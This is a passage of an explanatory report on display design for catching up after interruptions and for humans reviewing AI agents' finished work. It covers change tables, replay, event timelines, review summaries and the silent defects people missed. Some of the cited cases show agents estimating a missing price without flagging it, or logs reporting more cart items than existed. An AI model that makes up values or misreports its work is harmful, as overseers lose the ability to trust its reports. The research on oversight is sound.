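A change in plain view usually comes with a flicker or movement that draws the eye. If the screen goes blank during the change, the viewer misses this signal and has to compare the new picture with a memory of the old one. According to *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), such memories hold little beyond the details the viewer needed at the time.

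An interruption has the same effect as a long blank screen, and the effect is worse if things move in the meantime. Someone who returns to a map of fifty aircraft after two minutes away must first work out which symbol is the aircraft that was turning towards the ship. This can be nearly impossible if the symbols look alike.

A display of the current state doesn't solve the problem, because different histories can lead to the same state. At 14:03, the cooling operator's screen would show pump A stopped, pump B running and bay 2 hot, whether pump A had a clogged filter or a colleague had stopped it for maintenance while it was healthy. The operator could simply restart a healthy pump, but restarting one with a clogged filter would achieve little.

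St. John and Smallman report that people monitoring naval airspace with only a live map missed 48 percent of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, and 30 percent of the changes that occurred while they were watching. A record of changes may therefore help operators even without an interruption.

### A change table linked to the map

CHEX, short for Change History EXplicit, is a change history table whose rows are linked to a map. The software checks every aircraft against set criteria, such as a descent below 10,000 feet. When an aircraft meets one, the software adds a row with the time, the aircraft's number and the change. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other rows. Selecting an aircraft on the map highlights its rows in the table.

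Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, describe their first test of it, from 2003. Undergraduates watched a simplified naval airspace with either 13 or 40 aircraft and had to identify the most threatening changes as fast as they could. They did this while monitoring and also on returning from a minute of mental arithmetic. The test compared four displays:

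- a plain map of the current situation
- the map with a static text table beside it, which listed each change in order of time
- the map and static table, with a red circle on the map around every changed aircraft
- the map with CHEX, whose table users could also sort by aircraft or by type of change.

Participants using the plain map correctly identified only 34 percent of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26 percent after they tried the task. Confidence rose among those who used CHEX.

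The static table improved performance. It is close to a message list, except that software has already picked out the changes that matter, so picking them out seems to help even without links. But users still had to gather the rows about one aircraft from different parts of the table and then find that aircraft on the map.

The red circles brought no further improvement, though they should have made the second job easier. They all looked the same, so a participant who saw a dozen of them could tell where changes had happened but not which one to examine first.

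On the crowded map, people identified changes 80 percent faster with CHEX than with the plain map, and 40 percent faster than with the circles. Since the circles had added nothing to the static table, CHEX's gain over the table was probably similar to its gain over the circles. The same two researchers later gave a smaller figure for the difference between CHEX and the circles, saying that the circles required 29 percent more time. CHEX also worked about as well with 40 aircraft as with 13.

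It is unclear how much of this gain came from the links, because CHEX was also the only table that users could sort. Sorting by aircraft suited the task because it grouped all the changes made by one suspicious aircraft. Adding links to a long table but leaving it in strict time order may not bring the full gain.

### Instant replay

Instant replay is a fast playback of the period the operator missed. Its appeal is that the operator can watch each change happen instead of reading about it. St. John, Smallman and Manes compared it with CHEX in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005). Their 35 participants, who included students and members of the public, each used one of five displays for three 15-minute scenarios.

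The map held about 50 aircraft, and each scenario contained an average of 36 significant changes. About half of these changes were aircraft crossing a range ring while approaching the participant's ship. These were the easiest to infer, because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. Other changes included new arrivals, sudden descents and turns towards the ship. To report a change, participants selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed.

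The screen went blank five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. The basic replay then let participants rewind the map to the start of the latest interruption and play it at 20 times normal speed until it caught up with the present. A second version added a red triangle and a popping sound at each change, but removed the triangles when the replay ended. A fourth group had no replay but saw the triangles on the live map, where each one stayed until the participant reported that change.

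In the results below, the shares of changes reported come from Smallman and St. John, who described the same experiment.

| Display | Significant changes reported | Time to report a change from an interruption | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live map only | 60% | 23 s | in between |
| Basic replay | 60% | 32 s | in between |
| Replay with markers | nearly 80% | not reported | in between |
| Markers on live map | few missed | not reported | most |
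| CHEX | 100% | 10 s | fewest |

Overall, people responded 57 percent faster with CHEX than with the live map. The paper also gives a response time of 1 second for changes that occurred in view of CHEX users. That doesn't fit the overall figure, since fewer than half the changes occurred during interruptions, so the exact times need some caution. The ranking of the displays is clearer. When St. John and colleagues analysed easy and hard changes separately, basic replay was slower than every other display, including the map with no help.

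Replay did worse partly because the viewer still has to spot the changes. A two-minute interruption contained five or six of them, and at 20 times normal speed they go past in

120 / 20 = 6 seconds

That is about one change a second, spread among 50 moving symbols. The symbols also didn't show altitude, so a viewer could not have seen a sudden descent on the replayed map.

Replay also in effect makes the interruption longer, because the operator can't see the present while the past is on screen. Participants started the basic replay more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions. If each replay lasted 5 seconds, 32 replays took 160 seconds, more than a quarter of the nine and a half minutes in which the map was available. People used it as often in the last scenario as in the first, so they apparently didn't notice that it was slowing them down.

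The triangles made changes easier to find, but in the replay they disappeared before the participant could act on all of them. On the live map they stayed, and people missed few changes. However, a triangle showed only that an aircraft had changed, while CHEX stated the change in words. People using the triangles often guessed what the change was, which explains the many wrong reports.

The task favored CHEX because the table listed the same significant changes that participants had to report, so they could work down the rows. The perfect score shows that reading a listed change is easier than spotting one, but not that participants understood what the changes meant or would have responded well. It also depends on software that catches every significant change.

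### Bookmarks and replay for unmanned aircraft

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought that replay had failed because of its design, which didn't let users choose which events to replay and made them sit through the quiet stretches between events. In 2006 the team tested an alternative with people who each supervised four unmanned aircraft, rerouting them around threats and making sure they struck targets on time.

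The display was an event-driven timeline on a separate screen, with a row for each aircraft, one for threats and one for targets. Each event was marked with an icon called a bookmark, and selecting it showed the map as it had been at that moment. A second version could also replay a chosen stretch at about ten times normal speed. For comparison, people without the timeline still had a message history, which showed critical messages in red.

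Nine students took part, divided among the three conditions. Each worked for 35 minutes and left the room six times to spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. On their return they faced either a simple decision, with one possible solution, or a complex one, in which the best solution depended on what had happened while they were away. In one complex case, a threat had appeared across an aircraft's route, and the aircraft could pass it on either side. The threat had been drifting south during the interruption, so the northern route was better, but the current map alone did not show this.

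Participants with either timeline detected 90 percent of the events, compared with 75 percent for those with only the message history. Recovery time did not differ significantly between the displays (p = .632). Scott and colleagues report that simple decisions were significantly more accurate with the timelines, but their p-value of .102 is just above the lenient threshold of .1 that they set. For complex decisions, where the history should have mattered most, accuracy was no better with the timelines (p = .816).

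The study had only nine participants, so it could detect only very large effects. Its observations of how people worked are more informative. People with the message history had to find the new event among the other messages and work out from its timestamp how recent it was. On the timeline, they could see how recent it was from its position. But people with a timeline usually read both the bookmarks and the messages before acting, which may have slowed them when the decision was simple. After complex changes, people tended to recover faster with bookmarks alone than with the animated version, probably because they could jump straight from one event to the next.

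Several participants found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the threat and target bookmarks to make decisions and looked at the aircraft's status changes mainly to complete the event report the experiment required. Scott and colleagues therefore recommended showing only events related to the operator's goals.

### An event timeline for a team supervisor

The next version followed that advice. *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) tested it with people playing a mission commander who oversaw three simulated operators. Each operator had three unmanned aircraft and searched for threats ahead of a convoy. Commanders could stop the convoy, change its route, reassign aircraft or request outside intelligence.

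The timeline had four rows: attacks on the convoy, lost aircraft, strikes due too late to protect the convoy, and breaks in communication. It covered the past ten minutes and the next five. Selecting an attack marked its location on the main map with a red cross. The timeline was on a tablet, while the map and status displays filled three large wall screens.

Twenty-four people took part, half of them with military training. Each completed one trial with the timeline and one without, and in each trial had to leave the mission twice for a two-minute map search. In both trials they also had a message log and a chart of upcoming threats and strikes. They took an average of 9.8 seconds to recover from an interruption with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it.

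They also made better decisions. Sasangohar used McNemar's test, which leaves out people who did equally well in both conditions and compares the rest. If b people did better with the timeline and c did better without it, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The thesis gives 4.167 for simple decisions and 5.786 for complex ones. With 24 participants, the only whole numbers that produce these values are

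simple: (|6 − 0| − 1)² / 6 = 4.167

complex: (|12 − 2| − 1)² / 14 = 5.786

On simple decisions, 6 people did better with the timeline, none did worse, and 18 did equally well either way. On complex decisions, 12 did better, 2 did worse, and 10 did equally well either way. Both results are statistically significant.

This is the strongest result here for an event timeline over a message log, but the conditions favored the timeline. Wan's earlier study of the tool, in 2007, found no significant effect. Its interruptions lasted only a minute, and many participants said they remembered the situation. Sasangohar doubled the length of the interruptions, made the distracting task more absorbing and designed harder scenarios, partly so that participants would find the tool useful. Together, the studies suggest that a timeline helps when an operator has been away too long to rely on memory, but they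 can't show how long that is because Sasangohar changed several things at once.

Looking back and forth between the tablet and the wall could distract people. In a second study, fourteen people with military training compared the tablet version with one built into the bottom of the main map. Most preferred the built-in version, but the display's position had no significant overall effect on recovery time and did not significantly change the accuracy of either kind of decision.

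The built-in timeline tended to slow recovery before simple decisions and speed it up before complex ones, a significant interaction with difficulty. The timeline's position may not explain this, because the new design also cut the history from ten minutes to two and changed how the events looked. Two minutes of history was enough in the experiment only because every interruption lasted two minutes.

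### When a change table got in the way

The CHEX participants only had to find changes. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar table with people who had other work at the same time. Sixty-two students defended a simulated ship by classifying each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judging how soon hostile ones would reach the ship, and launching missiles at them.

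One group had only the ordinary display. A second group also had a change history table, which was linked to the radar and sortable like CHEX but listed every change, important or not. The third had a temporal overview display, which showed each aircraft as a bar moving towards a line marked "now". If the end of the bar crossed the line, the aircraft hit the ship. This display showed the time remaining but not what the aircraft had done earlier.

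Everyone completed sixteen four-minute scenarios. In half of them, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while participants answered questions about the mission. The time from the end of the interruption to their first action was:

| Display | Time to first action |
|---|---|
| No support | 2.15 s |
| Change history table | 2.57 s |
| Temporal overview display | 2.95 s |

People with either the temporal overview display or the change table were significantly slower to resume their task than people with no support. They also took longer to return to their normal pace of decisions, although this difference was marginal (p = .08). People with the temporal overview display destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later, when the aircraft were closer to the ship. People with the change table tended to do the same, and they reported a higher mental load than people with no support.

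In the 40 seconds after an interruption, the temporal display received only about 7 percent of people's viewing time and the change table 5 percent. Yet having a tool seems to have changed how people looked at the rest of the screen. Those without one moved their eyes between parts of the screen more often, while those with one concentrated on the centre of the radar. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to consult the tool added to an already heavy load and narrowed people's attention.

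The experiment was not a fair test of whether a change table helps people catch up. The researchers deliberately had no aircraft turn hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it, to separate the effect of breaking someone's concentration from the effect of missing an event. Participants therefore had no new attack to discover, and reading the table took time with little chance of a benefit. The weaker defence is harder to dismiss, because it did not depend on whether a scenario contained an interruption.

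### Arrows on a ship's display

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses a ship's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place, for example while it lays pipe. Participants monitored nine fluctuating numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. After an alarm, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship, and the correct response depended on what had changed.

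The correct choice depended on which values had passed a fixed limit and which had changed abnormally. For example, a wind speed of 12 metres per second might be acceptable if it had been steady, but abnormal if it had risen from 8. Someone returning to the display could see the current speed but had to know the earlier one to choose correctly.

The support was simple. When a value rose or fell by more than a set amount within five seconds, an arrow appeared beside it and stayed there. Twenty-two students, none with experience of the job, each worked through twelve scenarios, with and without the arrows and with and without an interruption of about two minutes. These are the averages, with the last response time calculated from the others in the paper:

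| Condition | Correct responses | Time for correct responses | Mental workload (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |
| Uninterrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
| Uninterrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought accuracy back to about the level of people who had watched throughout, but they helped much less with speed. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that people still needed time to remember what they had been doing, which they couldn't learn from an arrow beside a number.

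Without interruptions, accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with the arrows, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the abstract, the arrows also increased workload in this condition, but the results section reports only a small rise, from 50 to 53, with no separate test. The study therefore gives good reason to offer the arrows after an absence, but little evidence for or against leaving them on all the time.

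### Building a change table

For the cooling operator, who left at 13:20 and returned at 14:03, a change table might contain three rows:

| Time | Object | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 13:32 | pump A | working harder to hold flow for 10 minutes |
| 14:02 | cooling loops | fault manager switched from A to B |
| 14:02 | bay 2 | above limit, still warming |

The builder must first decide which changes are significant. Hodgetts and colleagues concluded that their table needed a filter to put the important changes at the top. The four-row timeline helped commanders, while the more cluttered one had shown no clear gain in speed. These comparisons are indirect because the tasks also differed. A sensible starting point is to list only changes that could alter the operator's next decision and let the operator open the full record from each row.

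As with grouped events, the software will miss any change that no rule covers, and the table will still look complete. The display should therefore clearly show which kinds of change the software can detect. It should also show when the software last received data, so that people don't mistake a broken connection for a lack of activity.

Linking each row to the object it mentions saves the operator from searching for that object. Selecting "pump A" should highlight the pump on the live diagram and show its speed since 13:20, while the current readings stay in view. If the display offers replay, selecting a row should jump to that moment so the operator doesn't have to play through forty minutes of steady flow to reach it.

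The best order depends on what the operator has to do next. Sorting by urgency puts bay 2 at the top, which is right if the operator has eleven minutes before its power goes off. Sorting by time, oldest first, lists pump A first, then the filter. Sorting by object is useful when a table has thirty rows and six of them concern one pump. Operators should be able to switch between these orders, but the table should open sorted by urgency, because an operator in a hurry may not change the order.

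Marking every changed object works poorly on a crowded map, while nine numbers with arrows beside them leave more room. St. John and Smallman also describe a task, supervising a team on a mission, in which showing new messages directly on the map and hiding older ones until somebody asked for them worked better. They suggest that extra clutter may be worth accepting just after an interruption, when catching up is the main job, and that a side table may be better the rest of the time.

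Hodgetts and colleagues propose nearly the opposite. They would remove the support just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bring it back gradually. Their participants had to shoot down aircraft within seconds and had no new attack to catch up on. The cooling operator has several minutes and needs to know about the pump, so showing the changes on return makes more sense. The marks should stay until the operator acknowledges them, since people missed more changes when the triangles vanished at the end of a replay.

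## Checking work the agent has finished

Once the billing agent has finished, its operator has to decide whether to accept the work. The operator can err by accepting bad work, which is overreliance, or by rejecting good work and wasting time redoing it. A display that merely makes people suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase needless rejections, so a study of such displays has to count both errors.

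The decision is hardest when the work contains a silent error, a fault that produces no warning and looks plausible, like the 445 prices left in euros. Operators can't rely on the agent to point out such faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's explicit error message as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool had worked. A display that highlighted only the problems the agent reported would miss about four in ten of these silent errors and raise false alarms.

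### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research prototype that operates a web browser. It shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that users can open from the text.

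In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent alone and come back later. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
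| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Errors in the aquarium task were less visible. The most common was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of those participants noticed, none of whom got the correct answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question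 and the other because they happened to be watching then.

Participants found the text, screenshots and plans long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer or opened the trace only when the answer looked unlikely. A total based on an estimated ticket price looks plausible, so it would not prompt them to check. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

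Some faults were also a matter of judgement. One participant decided that five tuna recipes were enough after noticing that the agent had missed the sixth. Others changed their goal after seeing a result. A display can't settle such questions, but it can show the agent's choices so the operator can decide whether they matter.

### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the team made three kinds of summary by hand and kept the full trace available beside each:

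- Flowchart drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined in sequence.
- Citation gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they had set the tasks and were returning to finished runs. They judged whether each output was correct, or could say they didn't have enough information. Each design had its own three tasks, two with incorrect outputs and one with a correct one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

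| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

Specification did best, but only six judgements on wrong outputs separate it from Flowchart, and the difference may come from the tasks. The scoring also varied, since "insufficient information" counted as a correct judgement for both of Citation's wrong outputs but for only one of the two in each other design. People using Specification took over two minutes longer and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading.

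On average, participants liked Specification best. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, the full Magentic-UI trace came first. People had missed many errors with that trace in the first study, so a builder shouldn't choose a review display by asking users which one seems most thorough.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Participants who accepted a wrong output most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

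In the aquarium task, for example, a summary of the run might list four steps: find the price of a pass, find the price of a ticket, multiply by four visits, and compare the totals. Most people would follow the same steps, so they find nothing to object to. But "find the price of a ticket" appears in the summary whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up. The reader has checked only the plan but thinks they have checked the work. Similarly, a flowchart of the billing run would look the same whether the script converted all 48,655 prices or only 48,210.

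A process display can reveal a missing step. In the second study, one task asked for hikes recommended by people with children. A participant correctly rejected the answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. An operator needs to see the sequence of steps to notice an omission like this, and the contents of each step to notice one that the agent carried out incorrectly.

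Supporting evidence could also reassure people too much. Some accepted a wrong output because they saw evidence for every criterion they could think of, and some didn't open every screenshot when a point rested on several. Similarly, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when people read a model's reasoning, their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

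An explanation can persuade people whether or not it reflects what caused the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers, and 25 people saw each type of explanation. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

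| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But for reasoning text, nearly all of the increase was in acceptance of right answers, while acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53 to 55 percent. The safer conclusion is that seeing the reasoning didn't help people reject wrong answers. Only showing arguments both for and against an answer noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by about six percentage points. A review display could similarly put the strongest reason to doubt the result beside the agent's summary.

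### The combined interface

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Selecting a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot.

Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per output and could use the web freely. They made 35 of 48 judgements correctly with the trace (72.9 percent) and 37 of 48 with the combined interface (77.1 percent).

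The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for right and wrong outputs, but its table of confidence ratings makes it possible to work them out. Participants rated their confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 7. With the ordinary trace, the average was 3.54 when they caught a wrong output and 3.64 when they accepted one. Only one way of dividing the 24 judgements of wrong outputs produces both averages:

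caught: 46 / 13 = 3.54

accepted: 40 / 11 = 3.64

The same method works for the combined interface, where the averages were 55 / 13 = 4.23 and 53 / 11 = 4.82. The counts in the next table are calculated from the paper's table; the paper does not report them.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
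| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The whole gain of two judgements came from people no longer rejecting right outputs. They caught no more errors than before.

Confidence rose most when people accepted wrong outputs, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.85. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, with a correction for small samples, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But the estimate comes from 11 judgements per display, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

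If the effect is real, the combined interface removes a useful warning. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident about the wrong outputs they accepted than about the right ones, and an operator could have used that doubt as a reason to look again. The gap disappeared with the combined interface.

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds to do so with the combined interface and 271 seconds with the trace (g = −0.65). The interval for this effect, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, so the combined interface may not be faster, although the paper presents the difference as a benefit.

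### Objections to the result

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small. The effect on overall accuracy was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have a large benefit or do moderate harm. The study found no evidence that the interface helps people catch errors, but it can't rule that out.

Participants had access to the web, and many used it to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Without that check, a good display might matter more, but so might a misleading tick, because people would have less to compare it with.

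The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account. This avoided the mistakes that software would have made in generating the annotations, but if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed it as complete too. Because the ticks repeated the agent's claims, the result provides little evidence about ticks that depend on a separate check, such as the database query in the billing run.

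Half of the participants also said the interface took a lot of learning, and each session lasted only an hour. Practice would probably make people faster, but it is less likely to correct false confidence, since people tend to check automation less as they get used to it working.

### A graph that exposed missing steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of the finished run. Their prototype, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's trace into connected boxes, one for each operation. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

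Twenty regular users of agents each reviewed some finished office tasks with only the chat window, which showed the prompt, a progress list and the output, and other tasks with both the chat window and the graph. They judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65 percent) and 7 of 23 without it (30 percent).

The size of the gain depended on the error:

| Error | Chat only | With graph |
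|---|---|---|
| Accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Saved old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the misdirected articles, where people could see that the branches led to the wrong places. The missing sheet appeared as a missing branch. The fictional place did not change the graph's structure, since "screen the applicant" looks the same whether the place is real or fictional. This pattern fits the earlier explanation of why a reasonable process misleads people, and may explain why Trace2Flow succeeded where the flowchart did poorly. The comparisons also differed, since Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a chat window, whereas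 users of the flowchart, citation and specification summaries all had the full trace.

Every run in the experiment contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The study therefore can't show whether the graph made people better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious. This gap is serious because the combined interface for Magentic-UI changed only how often people rejected good work.

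How people used the graph seems to matter too. Participants who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10, and those who looked only at the graph were wrong in both sessions. Participants chose their own methods, so part of this difference may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

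Rearranging the record of an agent's work doesn't always help people check it. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged a model's answers correctly in 16 of 18 cases with a timeline of its reasoning and in 17 of 18 with the raw text. The questions were easy, so the timeline had little room to improve on the text.

### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied silent errors directly. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as billing gym members or merging class times. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Before handing in a function, they had to run hidden checks on it and get a pass. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality.

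Each participant encountered each of three conditions twice. In one, the agent's code was correct. In the silent-defect condition, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In the visible-failure condition, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked, their heart activity and how long they took. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

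Operators fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of three tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second). An operator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the work is right.

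Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at checking got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code. Nearly everyone checked something, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The largest loss came before the second stage, because many people reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. In five cases, people misread the evidence that would have revealed the defect.

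A useful test of the billing function included a refund, because the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member paid 20 euros and was refunded 20 euros, the code would give a total of 20 instead of zero. Running the example again or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. People fixed this defect in 9 of 12 cases. They fixed only 1 of 12 in a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, where the test needed one class to end exactly when the next began. Average confidence in that task was still 4.08.

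Time on the task was a better guide than confidence to whether people resolved a defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they did and 5.8 when they didn't, though the longer time includes the repair. When they resolved a defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the most careful reviewers as idle. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

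Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, although practice with the interface could also have helped.

A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is tentative evidence.

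The experiment used short functions with planted defects and didn't compare displays. Its results don't show how many errors professional developers would miss in their own projects, because the rate depended heavily on the defect. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Showing assumptions and missing evidence

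Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that displays show assumptions, information the agent looked for and didn't find, sources it didn't consult, and paths that led nowhere, in addition to the list of its actions. They also suggest running a task along several paths to see whether the answers agree. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that systems explain what a passed check establishes, highlight untested requirements, and help people design and interpret a relevant test.

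For the billing run, an invented review screen that follows these proposals might look like this:

```
REQUIREMENT                 EVIDENCE                             STATUS
all prices in cents         query: 445 prices still in euros     CONTRADICTED
customer totals correct     tests passed; no refunds tested      PARTLY TESTED
old invoices unchanged      none                                 NOT CHECKED

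ASSUMPTION                  prices without a currency are in euros
NOT FOUND                   rounding rule for refunds
```

The status column is based on the evidence, not on the agent's report. The operator can see from "Partly tested" which test to run next. The assumption should link to the list of prices it affects, because whether it is safe depends on which prices those are. Contradicted and unchecked requirements belong at the top, since someone who sees a long column of green ticks may stop reading before reaching them.

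The screen can still omit a requirement that nobody thought of, so it should also link to the finished work, in this case an invoice as a customer would see it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use whose 4,286 automated tests all passed during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user found more of these failures than any other method did. This comparison favours human inspection, because it includes only failures that the tests had missed.

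The Magentic-UI studies also suggest cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they see the system's verdict. Before the status column appears, the billing operator might have to name one thing that could have gone wrong. This would address the most common breakdown in the coding study, where people checked without a specific risk in mind. But it would add work to every review, and neither team has tested whether it helps people catch more errors in an agent's finished work.

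## Finding where a run went wrong

When a customer has paid 2,000 euros for an item that costs 20, the billing agent's operator already knows the work is wrong and only has to find the cause. They can work back from the wrong invoice, whereas someone reviewing plausible work has no definite starting point.

### From the invoice back to the cause

The operator should find the first departure, which is the earliest point at which the run left the path to a correct result. It often comes before the first error message, and the billing run produced no error message. The operator should then trace what the departure and the wrong result depended on, and compare the run with one that succeeded. They can then test the suspected cause by changing a step and running the agent again.

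The item was overcharged because the checkout still contained edits from the abandoned step 30, which multiply every price by 100. The known fault, the 445 prices that the conversion script left in euros, was not the cause. The price table lists this item at 2,000, which is 20 euros in cents, so the script converted it correctly. The checkout edits were right for the plan at the time, and the run went wrong only when the agent began step 31 without undoing them. An operator looking for a wrong action there would not find one, because the mistake was an omission.

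Other invoices from the same run support this explanation. Items with one of the 445 unconverted prices were billed correctly, because those prices still needed to be multiplied by 100. Finishing the conversion without changing anything else would have caused overcharges on those items too. If another run produced correct invoices, the operator might find that the agent had removed its checkout edits before converting the table.

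To test the explanation, the operator removes the multiplication in a copy of the system and produces the invoices again. The new invoices list the 20-euro item at 20 euros, but they list a 20-euro item among the 445 at 20 cents. The run had two faults, and for the 445 items one had cancelled the other.

Error marks can also point to the wrong place. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to compare two interface techniques on a web page. The agent never produced the page, and the display marked three failed actions in red. The earliest was a web search that had hit a usage limit, but later searches worked, so this failure didn't affect the outcome. The other two were a shell command that was too long and a call to a tool that the agent didn't have. Both happened because the agent had no tool for writing files and had tried to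 fit its notes into a shell command instead.

The cause therefore existed before the agent's first step. A display should list the agent's tools and permissions at the start of the run, where an operator looking for what first went wrong will see them.

### Four displays tried on people

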